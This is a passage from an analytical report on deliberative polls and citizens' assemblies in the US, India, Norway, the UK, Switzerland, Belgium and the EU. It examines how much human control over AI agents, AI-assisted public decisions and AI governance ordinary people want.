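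The industry-wide forum of November 2025 asked 503 people in the United States and India about safeguards for AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. Meta gives a similar account and adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language.

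Neither account gives percentages from before and after deliberation, so we cannot tell whether participants became more or less cautious about medical and financial tasks during the event, or how many were won over by an approval requirement. The results are best read as a description of the conditions participants attached to agents. They are consistent with the gap in the glasses polls between autonomous capture and capture with permission.

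People might sensibly want to approve a bank transfer but not a grocery order. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong, approving a task takes time worth 50 cents to the user, and the user always catches the mistake. Without approval, the expected loss on a $20 grocery order is 40 cents, which is less than the 50 cents of time needed to check it. On a $5,000 transfer the expected loss is $100, so checking is worthwhile. If the agent got only one task in 20,000 wrong, the expected loss on the transfer would fall to 25 cents, and checking it would no longer be worthwhile.

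Someone who reasons like this wants control only for protection and should want less of it as agents improve. Participants in the industry-wide forum seem to have wanted control largely for this reason, because their caution increased with the size of the possible harm. But protection may not be the only reason people want control. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that before a national deliberative poll, Indians were very excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction. A clumsy message to a friend usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, so their reluctance may have had more to do with wanting to conduct their friendships themselves. The 2024 participants had a related concern, finding it more acceptable for an agent to help with a real-life relationship if the other person knew about it.

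### Liking AI more and wanting more control

Support for user control and positive views of AI both grew during the American glasses poll. The share of participants who said AI has positive effects on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. This measure combines three questions about everyday life, work and personal life, and the lab has used it in each round of polls with Meta.

| Year | Country | Before | After |
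|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| 2025 | India | 77.7% | 82.3% |

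The share with positive views rose all eleven times, though by only about a point in South Africa. These figures need the same caution as those on user control, because the table doesn't show how many people had no opinion. If the share with no opinion fell from 10% to 2% among Americans in 2025, which would be in line with their answers on user-directed capture, positive views rose from about 42% to 48% of those with an opinion. That is still an increase, but of 6 points instead of 9.

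Americans' ratings of the glasses suggest that some of the new warmth was real. On average, they became more inclined to think that AI glasses would help them do what they want in daily life (from 4.30 to 4.82) and what they need to do (from 4.54 to 4.95). Neither average reached the midpoint of the scale, and their views on how useful the glasses would be at work did not clearly change.

The weekend also took place amid a much gloomier public mood. Americans in 2025 ended their deliberations less positive than Americans in 2023 had been before starting theirs. The share who were positive after deliberation fell 7.2 points, from 54.4% in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025 (the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab puts the fall at 9.7 points, which doesn't match its own table). People's conclusions after a weekend of discussion evidently depend a good deal on the year in which they hold it.

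Most of the American participants who liked AI also wanted to be in charge of it. After deliberation, 47.2% had a positive view of AI's effects on their lives and 85.5% supported user-directed capture, so at least 32.7% held both views. That is about seven in ten of those with a positive view. These totals don't show how many people moved towards both views over the weekend.

The same person could come to like AI glasses more and also to want more control over them. Suppose someone rates the benefit of the glasses at 4, the expected harm at 3 if the glasses capture autonomously and 1 if they capture only on command, and the bother of giving commands at 2. Either version is worth 1 to them, so they have no preference. Over the weekend they hear about uses they hadn't thought of, which raises the benefit to 6, and about data leaks and unwilling bystanders, which raises the harm from autonomous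 capture to 5. Autonomous glasses are still worth 1 to them, but user-directed glasses are now worth 3, so they prefer the version they control.

The greater benefit doesn't affect the choice between the two settings, because the person gets it either way. The choice depends on how much harm the commands prevent and how much trouble they cause. The same arithmetic explains the exception participants made for disability. If the trouble of giving commands is 5 for someone instead of 2, user-directed glasses have a net value of zero for them, and they do better to let the glasses run by themselves.

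Participants in the 2023 poll seem to have learned about benefits and dangers together. At the same events, agreement rose both that chatbots reproduce biases and that they save companies time, and positive views of AI increased in all four countries. Many participants also tried the technology around the time of the forum. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. In Turkey in 2024, according to CDDRL, use of AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. People who start using a tool may well find it more helpful than they expected, and they have more reason to care about its settings.

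People may be positive about AI partly because they assume they have control over it, for example that they can switch an assistant off or that it will ask before spending their money. If so, removing these options would lower their approval, and companies would be wrong to treat growing approval as permission to remove them. The glasses polls can't test this, because participants didn't give their general view of AI on the assumption that users had no control.

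The combination also doesn't show that people value user control for its own sake. People can find AI helpful without trusting its judgment, and participants in the glasses polls gave many protective reasons for wanting control, above all privacy. A few of their remarks suggest that some also value control for itself. One American wanted "full control and independence" over how they used the glasses, and an Indian participant said that people should control the glasses and not the other way around. A poll could measure how common this attitude is by asking about glasses that never leaked data and recorded only people who had agreed to it. Anyone who still insisted on giving every command would have a reason other than privacy, though it might only be a practical one, such as not wanting to sort through hours of footage.

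## Human judgment in decisions about people

A person who wears AI glasses gives up some control if the glasses decide when to record. But if software chooses the town where a refugee will live, the official who used to make that choice loses control, not the refugee. The refugee may lose other things, such as a decision-maker who can listen, explain and make an exception.

Informed people have accepted AI in several kinds of decisions about people. In some medical cases they preferred software that nobody could explain, because it was more accurate. They were more reluctant to accept AI in criminal justice. It isn't always clear whether they accepted AI as an adviser to officials or as a replacement.

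### The Norwegian experiment

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll on three possible uses of AI by the Norwegian authorities: deciding where refugees settle after getting permission to stay, deciding which prisoners to release on parole, and choosing which people on sick leave the welfare agency, NAV, should invite to a meeting about returning to work. None of these is a decision to grant or refuse a benefit, and people might feel differently about using AI for that.

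The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population, and 207 (fewer than 1%) took part, 118 in the deliberation and 89 in the comparison group. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), participants and non-participants were similar in gender, income and place of birth, but 61% of participants had higher education, against 36% of non-participants. Weighting the answers by age, gender and county hardly changed the results, but it doesn't correct for the difference in education.

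The participants deliberated in June or September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They read background material and met in small groups on the same Stanford platform as the later chatbot forum. Each group voted on two questions for the experts, and a member of the research team asked the most popular ones in a plenary session. The participants then repeated the process with new discussion points.

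Participants rated each use of AI before and after deliberating, on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

| Use of AI | Participants' average | Comparison group's average | Estimated effect of deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.94 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.85 |
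| Granting parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +1.00 |

(The estimates differ slightly from what the averages imply, apparently because they leave out people who skipped a question. The supplement also seems to have swapped the labels for parole and refugees, and the table above corrects this.)

These effects are large for a single day, roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of participants' initial ratings. All three are statistically significant, but because the sample was so small, the true effect on parole could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 points. The average rating for parole moved from the opposing side of the scale to the supporting side, but ended only about halfway between "neither oppose nor support" and "support somewhat". Even the most popular use fell well short of "support strongly".

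Using AI in parole decisions was 0.70 points less popular than using it in refugee settlement before deliberation and 0.74 points less popular afterwards. Support for all three uses rose by about the same amount. People's greater wariness of AI in parole decisions therefore probably doesn't come from lacking the kind of information that the organisers supplied.

Participants' ratings of their own knowledge also rose relative to the comparison group, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale for AI and about 0.5 for how the authorities settle refugees and choose people for the meetings. They still ended the day rating their knowledge of AI slightly below "somewhat good". Arnesen and colleagues see the results as experimental support for a pattern in earlier surveys, in which people who know more about AI are more willing to have it used. This is plausible, but participants read, talked and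 heard experts on the same day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowledge from the other effects of the day.

The same pattern appears between citizens and officials. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from fAIrgov, the research project behind the poll, describes a later survey of 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. Administrators reported knowing the most about AI and were the most supportive of using it to settle refugees, while citizens reported knowing the least and were the most sceptical. Knowledge need not be the reason, since administrators may also like AI because it could make their work easier.

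### Adviser or decider

The researchers asked how strongly people supported the authorities' use of AI "when deciding who should be paroled from prison". That wording covers both a parole board reading a risk score and software releasing prisoners by itself. The questions on refugees and sick leave were just as ambiguous. The results therefore show that participants came to accept a role for AI in these decisions, but not that they would let AI make them.

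Deliberation could have raised support just by changing which role for AI people had in mind. Suppose everyone rates AI as an adviser at 5 and AI as the sole decider at 3. Before the event, half assume the question is about an adviser and half assume it is about a decider, so the average is 4. If they then learn about tools that help officials, and all think of an adviser, the average rises to 5. Nobody has become more willing to give up a human decision, yet the increase is about as large as those in Norway. There is no evidence that this happened, but the researchers would have needed separate questions about advisers and deciders to rule it out.

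AI can change how people see officials even when it only advises them. fAIrgov describes an experiment by König and Arnesen (2025) in which 4,569 Norwegians judged either a teacher who used AI to help assess students or an official who used it to allocate money among schools. Using AI made both seem less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger for people who deal directly with citizens. Johannesson and Arnesen (2025) found in another experiment that citizens tend to care less about officials' technical expertise when those officials use AI as support, and sometimes want officials who are more like themselves. These respondents hadn't deliberated, so their answers may have been first impressions. But the results suggest that people expect some fellow feeling from an official as well as skill, and see AI mainly as a substitute for the skill.

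### Accuracy against explanation

Officials can usually give reasons for their decisions, but some of the most accurate AI systems can't. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, which considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made them less accurate. A health research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, funded the work. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days, questioned expert witnesses and received £500 each.

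The organisers matched the jurors to the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and also in their attitude to automation. Beforehand, 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with the idea of fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. The jurors then chose between three imaginary systems:

- System A follows explicit rules. It is less accurate than human experts, but people can trace its reasoning from start to finish.
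- System B combines many simple decision trees. It is as accurate as human experts, and people can tell which factors matter but not how they matter.
- System C uses deep learning. It is more accurate than human experts and gives no explanation.

The jurors voted separately on diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice scenario that involved predicting who would reoffend. The last column of the table shows how many of them thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to get an explanation.

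| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought an explanation important, but only 3 chose a system that would give one. At least 10 people therefore valued an explanation but gave it up for accuracy. Surveys that don't mention this trade-off can't show how people would make it. In one that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 doctors preferred AI that could explain itself, but the researchers hadn't asked them to give up any accuracy for this. Similarly, Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer group that supports regulating AI decisions, found overwhelming majorities of Americans in favour of explanations for AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct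 them. The jurors' votes suggest that people might still want explanations in hiring if they meant some loss of accuracy, since 27 of the 36 turned down the most accurate system there, but that a similar preference about diagnosis could well disappear.

All three systems were automated, so nobody could vote for a human decision. The votes show how much accuracy jurors would give up for an explanation, not whether they would replace the doctor. Van der Veer and colleagues report no votes from before the discussions, so we can't tell whether five days of evidence changed anyone's mind.

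The choice of witnesses may explain part of the gap between the medical scenarios and the others. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke survivors, which may have made accuracy feel urgent. In the others, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. On the other hand, 32 of the 36 jurors had come through a job website, so they probably found it easy to imagine being turned down for a job. The recruitment result also varied the most between the two juries. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B.

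### The jurors' reasons

Jurors often thought patients had little use for an explanation. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Another pointed out that specialist doctors aren't available around the clock to diagnose strokes. Some considered the most accurate system the fairest, because it would give people equal access to treatment. Van der Veer and colleagues add that patients already rely on doctors to make decisions about their health, so trusting someone or something else isn't new to them.

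The jurors still wanted doctors involved. They regarded telling patients about a decision and answering their questions as part of a doctor's job, even if software had matched the kidney. They asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake, and some worried that doctors who relied on the software would lose their skills. These concerns are more about human contact and accountability than about who makes the diagnosis.

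In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. They wanted applicants to learn something from a rejection. One juror said that this "gives me motivation to improve and hone my skills for the future". Some feared that past hiring decisions had built bias into the data, and thought explanations would help people find it. Others replied that human recruiters are biased too.

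The jurors debated criminal justice more passionately than anything else. One doubted that AI could discern "something as abstract as potential to reoffend", and another thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. Supporters of system A hoped a full explanation would help offenders change. They also expected more contact with police officers, in which "feelings and remorse will be taken into account". Eight jurors still chose the opaque system. Some jurors mentioned the risk to the public, and one said the system would remove the biases of individual officers.

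High stakes alone can't account for these differences, because jurors voted for software that nobody could explain even when lives were at stake. Higher stakes make it more important both to decide correctly and to be able to challenge a wrong decision, so they don't clearly favour either accuracy or explanation. It seems to matter more whether people agree on what a correct decision would be. A transplanted kidney either works or fails, so it is fairly easy to check which system predicts this better. People agree less about who the best applicant is, and records of reoffending show only the offences that came to light. Jurors who doubted that anyone could measure the accuracy of such predictions had little reason to give up an explanation for greater accuracy.

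Some of the jurors who chose system A for criminal justice may have seen it as the closest to a human decision. One praised the custody sergeant's experience and understanding of offenders. The juror who mentioned remorse may have thought it helps to predict whether someone will reoffend, in which case a better prediction could make the conversation unnecessary. Or the juror may have believed that an offender deserves to have another person listen before deciding. Organisers could find out which by asking jurors whether officers should hear offenders out even if this never improved the prediction.

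Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the rules on explanation should differ between fields, and that a universal right to an explanation could go against citizens' preferences and interests. They note that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, so people may not always have to choose between accuracy and explanation. The jurors' findings informed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. That guidance advises organisations to consider the context of each decision.

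### Human review and appeal in Colorado

Few deliberations have looked this closely at specific high-stakes decisions. *Better Together* (2024), a study of how explanations help lay people deliberate about AI, describes in-person discussions of high-stakes public systems as underexplored. Later exercises have covered public services more broadly. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) collected 26 citizens' expectations of AI in these services, and Sitra's *Summary* describes a Finnish online discussion that produced a rulebook for public authorities.

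People may find it easier to accept an automated decision if a human can overturn it afterwards. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 relies partly on this idea. Rice (2024), in *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, calls it the first comprehensive, risk-based approach to regulating AI in the United States, and says it gives consumers rights to information and appeal. The Act covers AI that makes consequential decisions, or is a "substantial factor" in making them, in areas including jobs, education, loans, health care, housing, insurance and essential government services. A company therefore can't escape the rules just by having an employee approve what the software recommends.

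In October 2025, before the Act took effect, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on its proposals with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The comparison groups had 273 and 67 members. According to the lab's overview, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of those who develop or use predictive systems. The overview describes the design but gives no results, so we can't tell from it whether deliberation strengthened the demand for human review. Even with results, the Colorado sample could give only a rough answer. If half of the 52 participants supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the national sample.

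The later dispute over the Act shows that a right of appeal can be burdensome. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* explains that the 2024 wording seemed to allow unlimited appeals, and that some companies and educational institutions warned that handling them would occupy most of their staff. In March 2026 a working group proposed a replacement that would require human review only where it was "commercially reasonable". Governor Jared Polis, quoted in Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026), said that under the proposal people would know in advance that an organisation was using AI, and after an unfavourable decision they could get more information, correct mistakes and ask for a human review.

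Colorado's legislature passed a compromise in May. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that organisations must tell people when they use AI for such decisions and give them a chance to appeal. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the privacy think tank FPF (2026). It exempts low-stakes and routine decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law also requires developers to provide instructions for "meaningful human review".

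These details would suit another deliberative poll. Almost anyone can support a right of appeal if they aren't told about the staff it requires. Participants could instead choose between an unlimited right of appeal, a right limited to serious decisions, and no right but a faster or cheaper service.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal can also make up for some lost accuracy. Let a be the share of decisions that a system gets right, and r the share of its errors that appeals correct. If appeals never overturn a correct decision, the final share of correct decisions is

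a + (1 − a)r.

Suppose an explainable system is right 85% of the time, and an opaque one is right 95% of the time but gives people no basis for an appeal. The explainable system matches the opaque one's accuracy if appeals correct two-thirds of its errors, because 0.85 + 0.15 × ⅔ = 0.95. A rejected job applicant might have time to appeal before the employer fills the post. A stroke patient needs treatment at once, so appeals could correct almost no errors, and the more accurate system is better. This may partly explain why the jurors gave up explanations so readily for strokes.

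But people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour, such as when the software wrongly rates a prisoner as safe. If half of the explainable system's errors favour the person concerned, appeals can correct at most the other half, and the final accuracy can't exceed 92.5%. The remaining mistakes harm other people, such as the victim of a new crime or a better-qualified applicant, who may never learn about the decision. Human control could prevent these mistakes only if a person checked favourable decisions too.

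The reviewer must also be willing to disagree with the software. One Coventry juror predicted that doctors using a machine that was almost always right would stop trusting their own judgment and sometimes follow the machine when it was wrong, especially if it gave no explanation. If reviewers behave like this, the right to human review will rarely help people.

Some people may want a human review even if it almost never changes the result, because they think a person who loses a job or a home deserves to be heard by another person. A poll could test for this by letting participants choose between an appeal to a human official and an appeal to a separate AI system, with figures showing that the AI system corrects more mistakes. Participants who believed the figures and still chose the official would have a reason for wanting human judgment besides correcting mistakes, and better software couldn't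 remove that reason.

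## Political control of AI in citizens' assemblies

Several citizens' assemblies have considered whether hospitals and employers should use AI at all, and which companies may build it. A right to appeal decisions about oneself gives people no say in these questions. Assembly members asked for human oversight, stricter rules for companies and sometimes global agreements, and they seem to have disagreed very little.

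### The Swiss assembly

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in choosing citizens by lot, designed the procedure. In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Demoscan's co-founder Nenad Stojanović says a citizens' assembly turns "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment".

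The organisers sent a survey to 7,000 random addresses. According to the EPFL AI Center's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery among these volunteers then selected 40 members who matched the population more closely in age, sex, education and political views. The lottery couldn't correct for interest in the subject, since only 2.5% of the people contacted had volunteered.

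The members' task was to make proposals on AI to political authorities and to society, and they chose the topics themselves. By the end of the first weekend they had eight groups of issues, which they reduced to five on the third day: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI's, and responsible practices. On the last day they drafted proposals under each heading and voted when they had to choose between proposals.

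The principle "AI, good servant, bad master" comes from the preamble to these proposals, where the members state that they "do not support AI making decisions in their place". They call for limits on autonomous decision-making by AI systems and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence".

The preamble gives several reasons for caution. AI may be developing too fast for politics, and young people in particular may become dependent on it. The members wanted people to keep human friends and to remain free not to use AI, and they found an "all-AI" world unappealing. The preamble mentions risks in general terms, but it doesn't argue that AI would make bad decisions. Participants in the polls on AI glasses, by contrast, mostly worried about leaks and unwanted recording.

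It is hard to tell how firmly the members held the principle. The preamble summarises remarks they made spontaneously at the end, and the EPFL AI Center reports neither a vote on the preamble nor counts for the votes on the proposals. The best evidence of agreement is an exit survey in which 39 members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, and none gave a negative rating.

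None of the proposals says what AI may or may not decide. The nearest is a call for legislation and an independent body to audit whether AI providers and users behave ethically. A short summary on the university's website, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describes the 20 proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", but human control is a theme of the preamble more than of the proposals. (The English version of the final report in fact numbers only 19 proposals.)

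In its article on the assembly, the EPFL AI Center states the principle more narrowly. It says the central message is that AI shouldn't decide autonomously in ways that weaken individual choice or create dependency. This version would allow software to match kidneys to patients, for example, since patients don't make that choice anyway. The preamble's wording might allow it too, if "in their place" refers to the members' own decisions and not to those of doctors and officials.

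Even the slogan is ambiguous. It adapts a proverb that calls fire a bad master because fire can be destructive, so it may mean that people should control AI to prevent harm. But some members may have objected to having any master, even a friendly one, as Sparrow does. The preamble's concern with dependence fits this second reading somewhat better. Organisers could have found out which reading members intended by asking whether they would accept AI as a good master.

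### How the assembly compares with the survey

Most people in French-speaking Switzerland wanted political control of AI before anyone deliberated. In the survey, 70% agreed that public authorities should strictly regulate its development and 12% disagreed. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities and research institutes. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% named the Swiss government, 6% named the companies and 27% didn't know.

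The assembly's demands for a federal AI office, new laws and an audit body fit these answers well. The survey had no question about autonomous decisions, so the two cannot be compared directly on that point. In the closest results, 63% were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, and 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of up to two political priorities. Data protection was the most popular priority, at 68%.

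The assembly gave more attention to work than the survey respondents did. Only about 17% of respondents made preventing unemployment and supporting workers a priority, although 59% worried about job losses. The members made work one of their five issues and proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for more funding for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities that bring people together, a subject the survey didn't cover.

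Deliberation may have made these concerns seem more important, but the format could also explain the difference. A respondent who cared most about privacy and then about dangerous AI had no choices left for jobs, whereas the assembly could include five issues. The assembly could also add subjects that a questionnaire had left out.

All 40 members had answered the survey before the organisers selected them, which gave a baseline for measuring changes of opinion. The final report gives only one change: on average, the members came to see AI significantly more favourably, in the statistical sense. So, much like the Americans who discussed AI glasses, they called for limits on AI's autonomy after a process that had made them like AI more. It is unknown whether they wanted those limits more or less than before. Repeating the question about strict regulation at the end would have helped to show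 this.

### The Belgian panel

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. It invited 16,200 people by letter and drew 60 by lot from the 1,170 who signed up. More than a third of the 60 were under 25, partly because young people would be voting in European elections for the first time. The panel met over three weekends between February and April. Each member received €320, and all but three stayed until the end.

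The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) lists the three questions participants had to answer: how they saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European political and private players should focus on over the next five years. The organisers asked for a general vision instead of detailed recommendations because AI was changing so fast that technical advice could soon become obsolete.

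One of the panel's nine key messages concerned "human in the loop", the principle that a person takes part in a decision made with AI. The members wanted people to be involved throughout the process, not just to have the final say, so that they could explain what was happening or intervene. A right of appeal after the decision would therefore not be enough. The members considered human involvement especially important when an organisation uses AI without someone's explicit consent and when the risk is high, as in medical diagnosis or decisions about loans.

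The members accepted that both humans and AI make mistakes, but thought it better for a human to decide, mainly because people can be held responsible. They added that a doctor who has known a patient for years may notice something the software misses. Some members partly disagreed, and thought AI could make diagnoses more objective by correcting for doctors' biases. The members also wrote that people have a fundamental need for human contact and feared it would disappear, a concern that more accurate software wouldn't remove.

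Unlike the English jurors who chose unexplained software for stroke and kidney cases, the Belgian members weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for a human decision. They might well have been more flexible if they had been. On defence, they could accept "a decision by a machine" if humans controlled its data and remained responsible for the result. They thought AI might hit targets more accurately and spare civilians, or even advise against entering a conflict. Oddly, they asked for less human involvement in killing than in prescribing medicine, and they didn't explain why.

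In other messages, the members warned that monopolies could endanger democracy, because a few mostly non-European companies could decide how AI develops. They preferred several European companies to a single European champion, and they wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules. They objected that the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators had recently agreed, treated deepfakes as low-risk. They also said that governments should have independent experts to help them decide faster, but that elected officials should make the final decisions.

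The members voted on each message, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU says that they approved all nine almost unanimously. It gives no vote counts but describes the objections. Two members doubted that the panel knew enough to include a message on the economic system, and another thought it would be too hard to make polluters pay for AI's environmental costs. One man abstained on the human-in-the-loop message because he had been able to take little part in the debate, though he agreed with the content.

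The organisers also gave the members a questionnaire at the beginning and end. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, while agreement that its development worried them fell from 3.5 to 2.8. This rise in trust could have helped to separate protective reasons for wanting human control from other reasons, but the questionnaire didn't ask about human control, and the members may have wanted much more of it in February than in April. There was also no comparison group.

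### The European panel and other exercises

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience was broader. According to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, recruiters went door to door in randomly chosen places to find people for a lottery that would select 150 participants from all 27 member states. They met in Brussels in September 2026, online in October and in Brussels again in November. According to iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* (2026), they were asked how to make democracy more resilient, meaning better able to handle threats and crises while preserving free elections, the rule of law and people's rights. Vesti.bg's *150 граждани от ЕС обсъдиха в Брюксел как да бъде укрепена демокрацията* reports that the participants themselves chose the main problems to work on.

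Besides AI, the participants discussed subjects including technological sovereignty, social media and inequality. Their 23 recommendations fall into four areas, one of them "information and technology". Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE* lists that area's aims as reliable information, safe online spaces and teaching people to recognise manipulation. Another aim is for people to benefit from new technologies while the risks are properly managed. This is a mild demand for public regulation, and it doesn't specify who should make the final decision when AI is involved. Neither Calea Europeană nor The Brussels Times gives the wording of individual recommendations or the votes on them. The European Commission will use the recommendations in its work on democratic resilience, but they aren't binding.

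A panel's silence about autonomous AI doesn't mean that its members accept it. In an earlier EU panel on preparing for crises, participants said little about war, although there was one in Europe at the time. The Brussels Times' *'An eye-opener': EU citizens are prepared for everything* quotes an outside expert who suggested that war was perhaps "out of scope" so that it wouldn't take over the discussion. Similarly, people who come to discuss democracy may have strong views on AI doctors or superintelligence but no occasion to give them.

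Citizens' panels also sometimes ask for more use of AI. In 2024, a European panel on hatred in society recommended using it to limit the spread of hate speech on social networks, according to Missions Publiques' *What conclusions for the European Citizens' Panel on combating hatred?*. This could be compatible with political control if public authorities set the rules. But the system would have to decide on many posts before any human saw them, so the recommendation fits badly with involving people throughout every decision.

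Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published the findings of a large consultation on AI in health care. The consultation wasn't a full citizens' assembly, but it included public deliberative sessions run by the Health Foundation, a charity. The public expected safety checks, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Contributors also wanted regulators to move quickly enough for patients to benefit. The MHRA combined views from these sessions with those of health workers, companies and other groups, so its findings can't show what participants in the sessions concluded on their own.

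### What kinds of control the members asked for

The Swiss and Belgian demands fall into four groups.

| Kind of demand | Swiss assembly | Belgian panel |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of systems | Limit autonomous decision-making (preamble only) | Involve people throughout high-risk decisions |
| Public regulation of companies | Create a federal AI office and an independent audit body; tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Let the EU remove AI systems from its market; act against monopolies; treat deepfakes as high-risk |
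| International limits | Create a basic legal framework for copyright, national and international | Reach global agreements on ethics, climate impact and social justice |
| Protection of human skills and relationships | Fund social, sporting and artistic activities; label human creations | Keep enough knowledge to take over if AI fails; use the time AI saves for human contact |

Calls for public regulation and international limits are demands for political control, while calls for human oversight mostly concern decisions about individuals. Members of the Belgian assembly wanted global agreements that would include basic rules for using AI in war. They knew that European rules alone wouldn't stop other powers, and they took the treaty against landmines as a model because some countries started it and others joined later. But they worried that agreements and controls could slow AI in Europe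 and help its competitors. They wanted both international limits and a fast European AI industry, and didn't say which they would give up if they couldn't have both.

The demands about skills and relationships come closest to self-authorship, though not very close. The Belgian members wanted people in every profession to know enough to take over from AI after a cyberattack or a power cut. Their reason was protective, but the same knowledge would also help people change course if they disliked how AI was changing their society. If people no longer knew how to run hospitals without AI, they could hardly vote to stop using it there. The Swiss members' hope for control instead of dependence could have the same basis.

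Their rejection of an "all-AI" world also suggests that they cared about what kind of society humans live in, not only whether it is safe. One Swiss objective is to promote AI that respects human rights and Swiss values "in order to shape the future of AI". But people can care strongly about what the future is like without minding who brings it about. Someone who wants more theatre and fewer chatbots might be happy for a wise AI to arrange this. Neither group considered who should direct humanity over centuries, or whether humans should do it even if a reliable AI system would do it better.

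### What near-unanimous approval can show

Near-unanimity seems to be strong evidence that few people in the wider public disagree. If fewer than about 95% of Belgians agreed with a message, the 57 remaining Belgian members would have had less than a 5% chance of approving it unanimously, assuming they were a random sample and voted independently.

The Belgian votes don't meet these conditions. Only about 7% of the people invited had signed up, and the members voted after working on the text together for three weekends, when some may have gone along with the group. For each message, they answered the question "Do you agree to put this message in the report", and a member could say yes out of respect for the others' work rather than support for the message. Members also had to vote on each message as a whole. The one on human in the loop called for both human contact and human decisions, so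 somebody who cared about seeing a doctor in person but didn't mind software making the diagnosis had good reason to approve it.

The remit also matters, because in both countries the organisers asked for advice on what human authorities should do and so assumed that these authorities would go on governing. A member who thought that an AI system should eventually make policy had no obvious place to propose it. The assemblies were therefore unlikely to reveal whether people wanted humans in charge at all, though they could show which institutions people wanted to be in charge.

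Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, also criticise the Belgian remit, but for treating the development of AI as inevitable. They attended the panel and argue that its questions allowed members to discuss how AI should develop but not whether it should. The more than 40 experts came mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among them. They also report that the speakers for the final weekend were changed to "re-balance" what the organisers saw as too much criticism of AI. They call this "citizenwashing", meaning that authorities create an illusion of public involvement to win support for a policy they already have.

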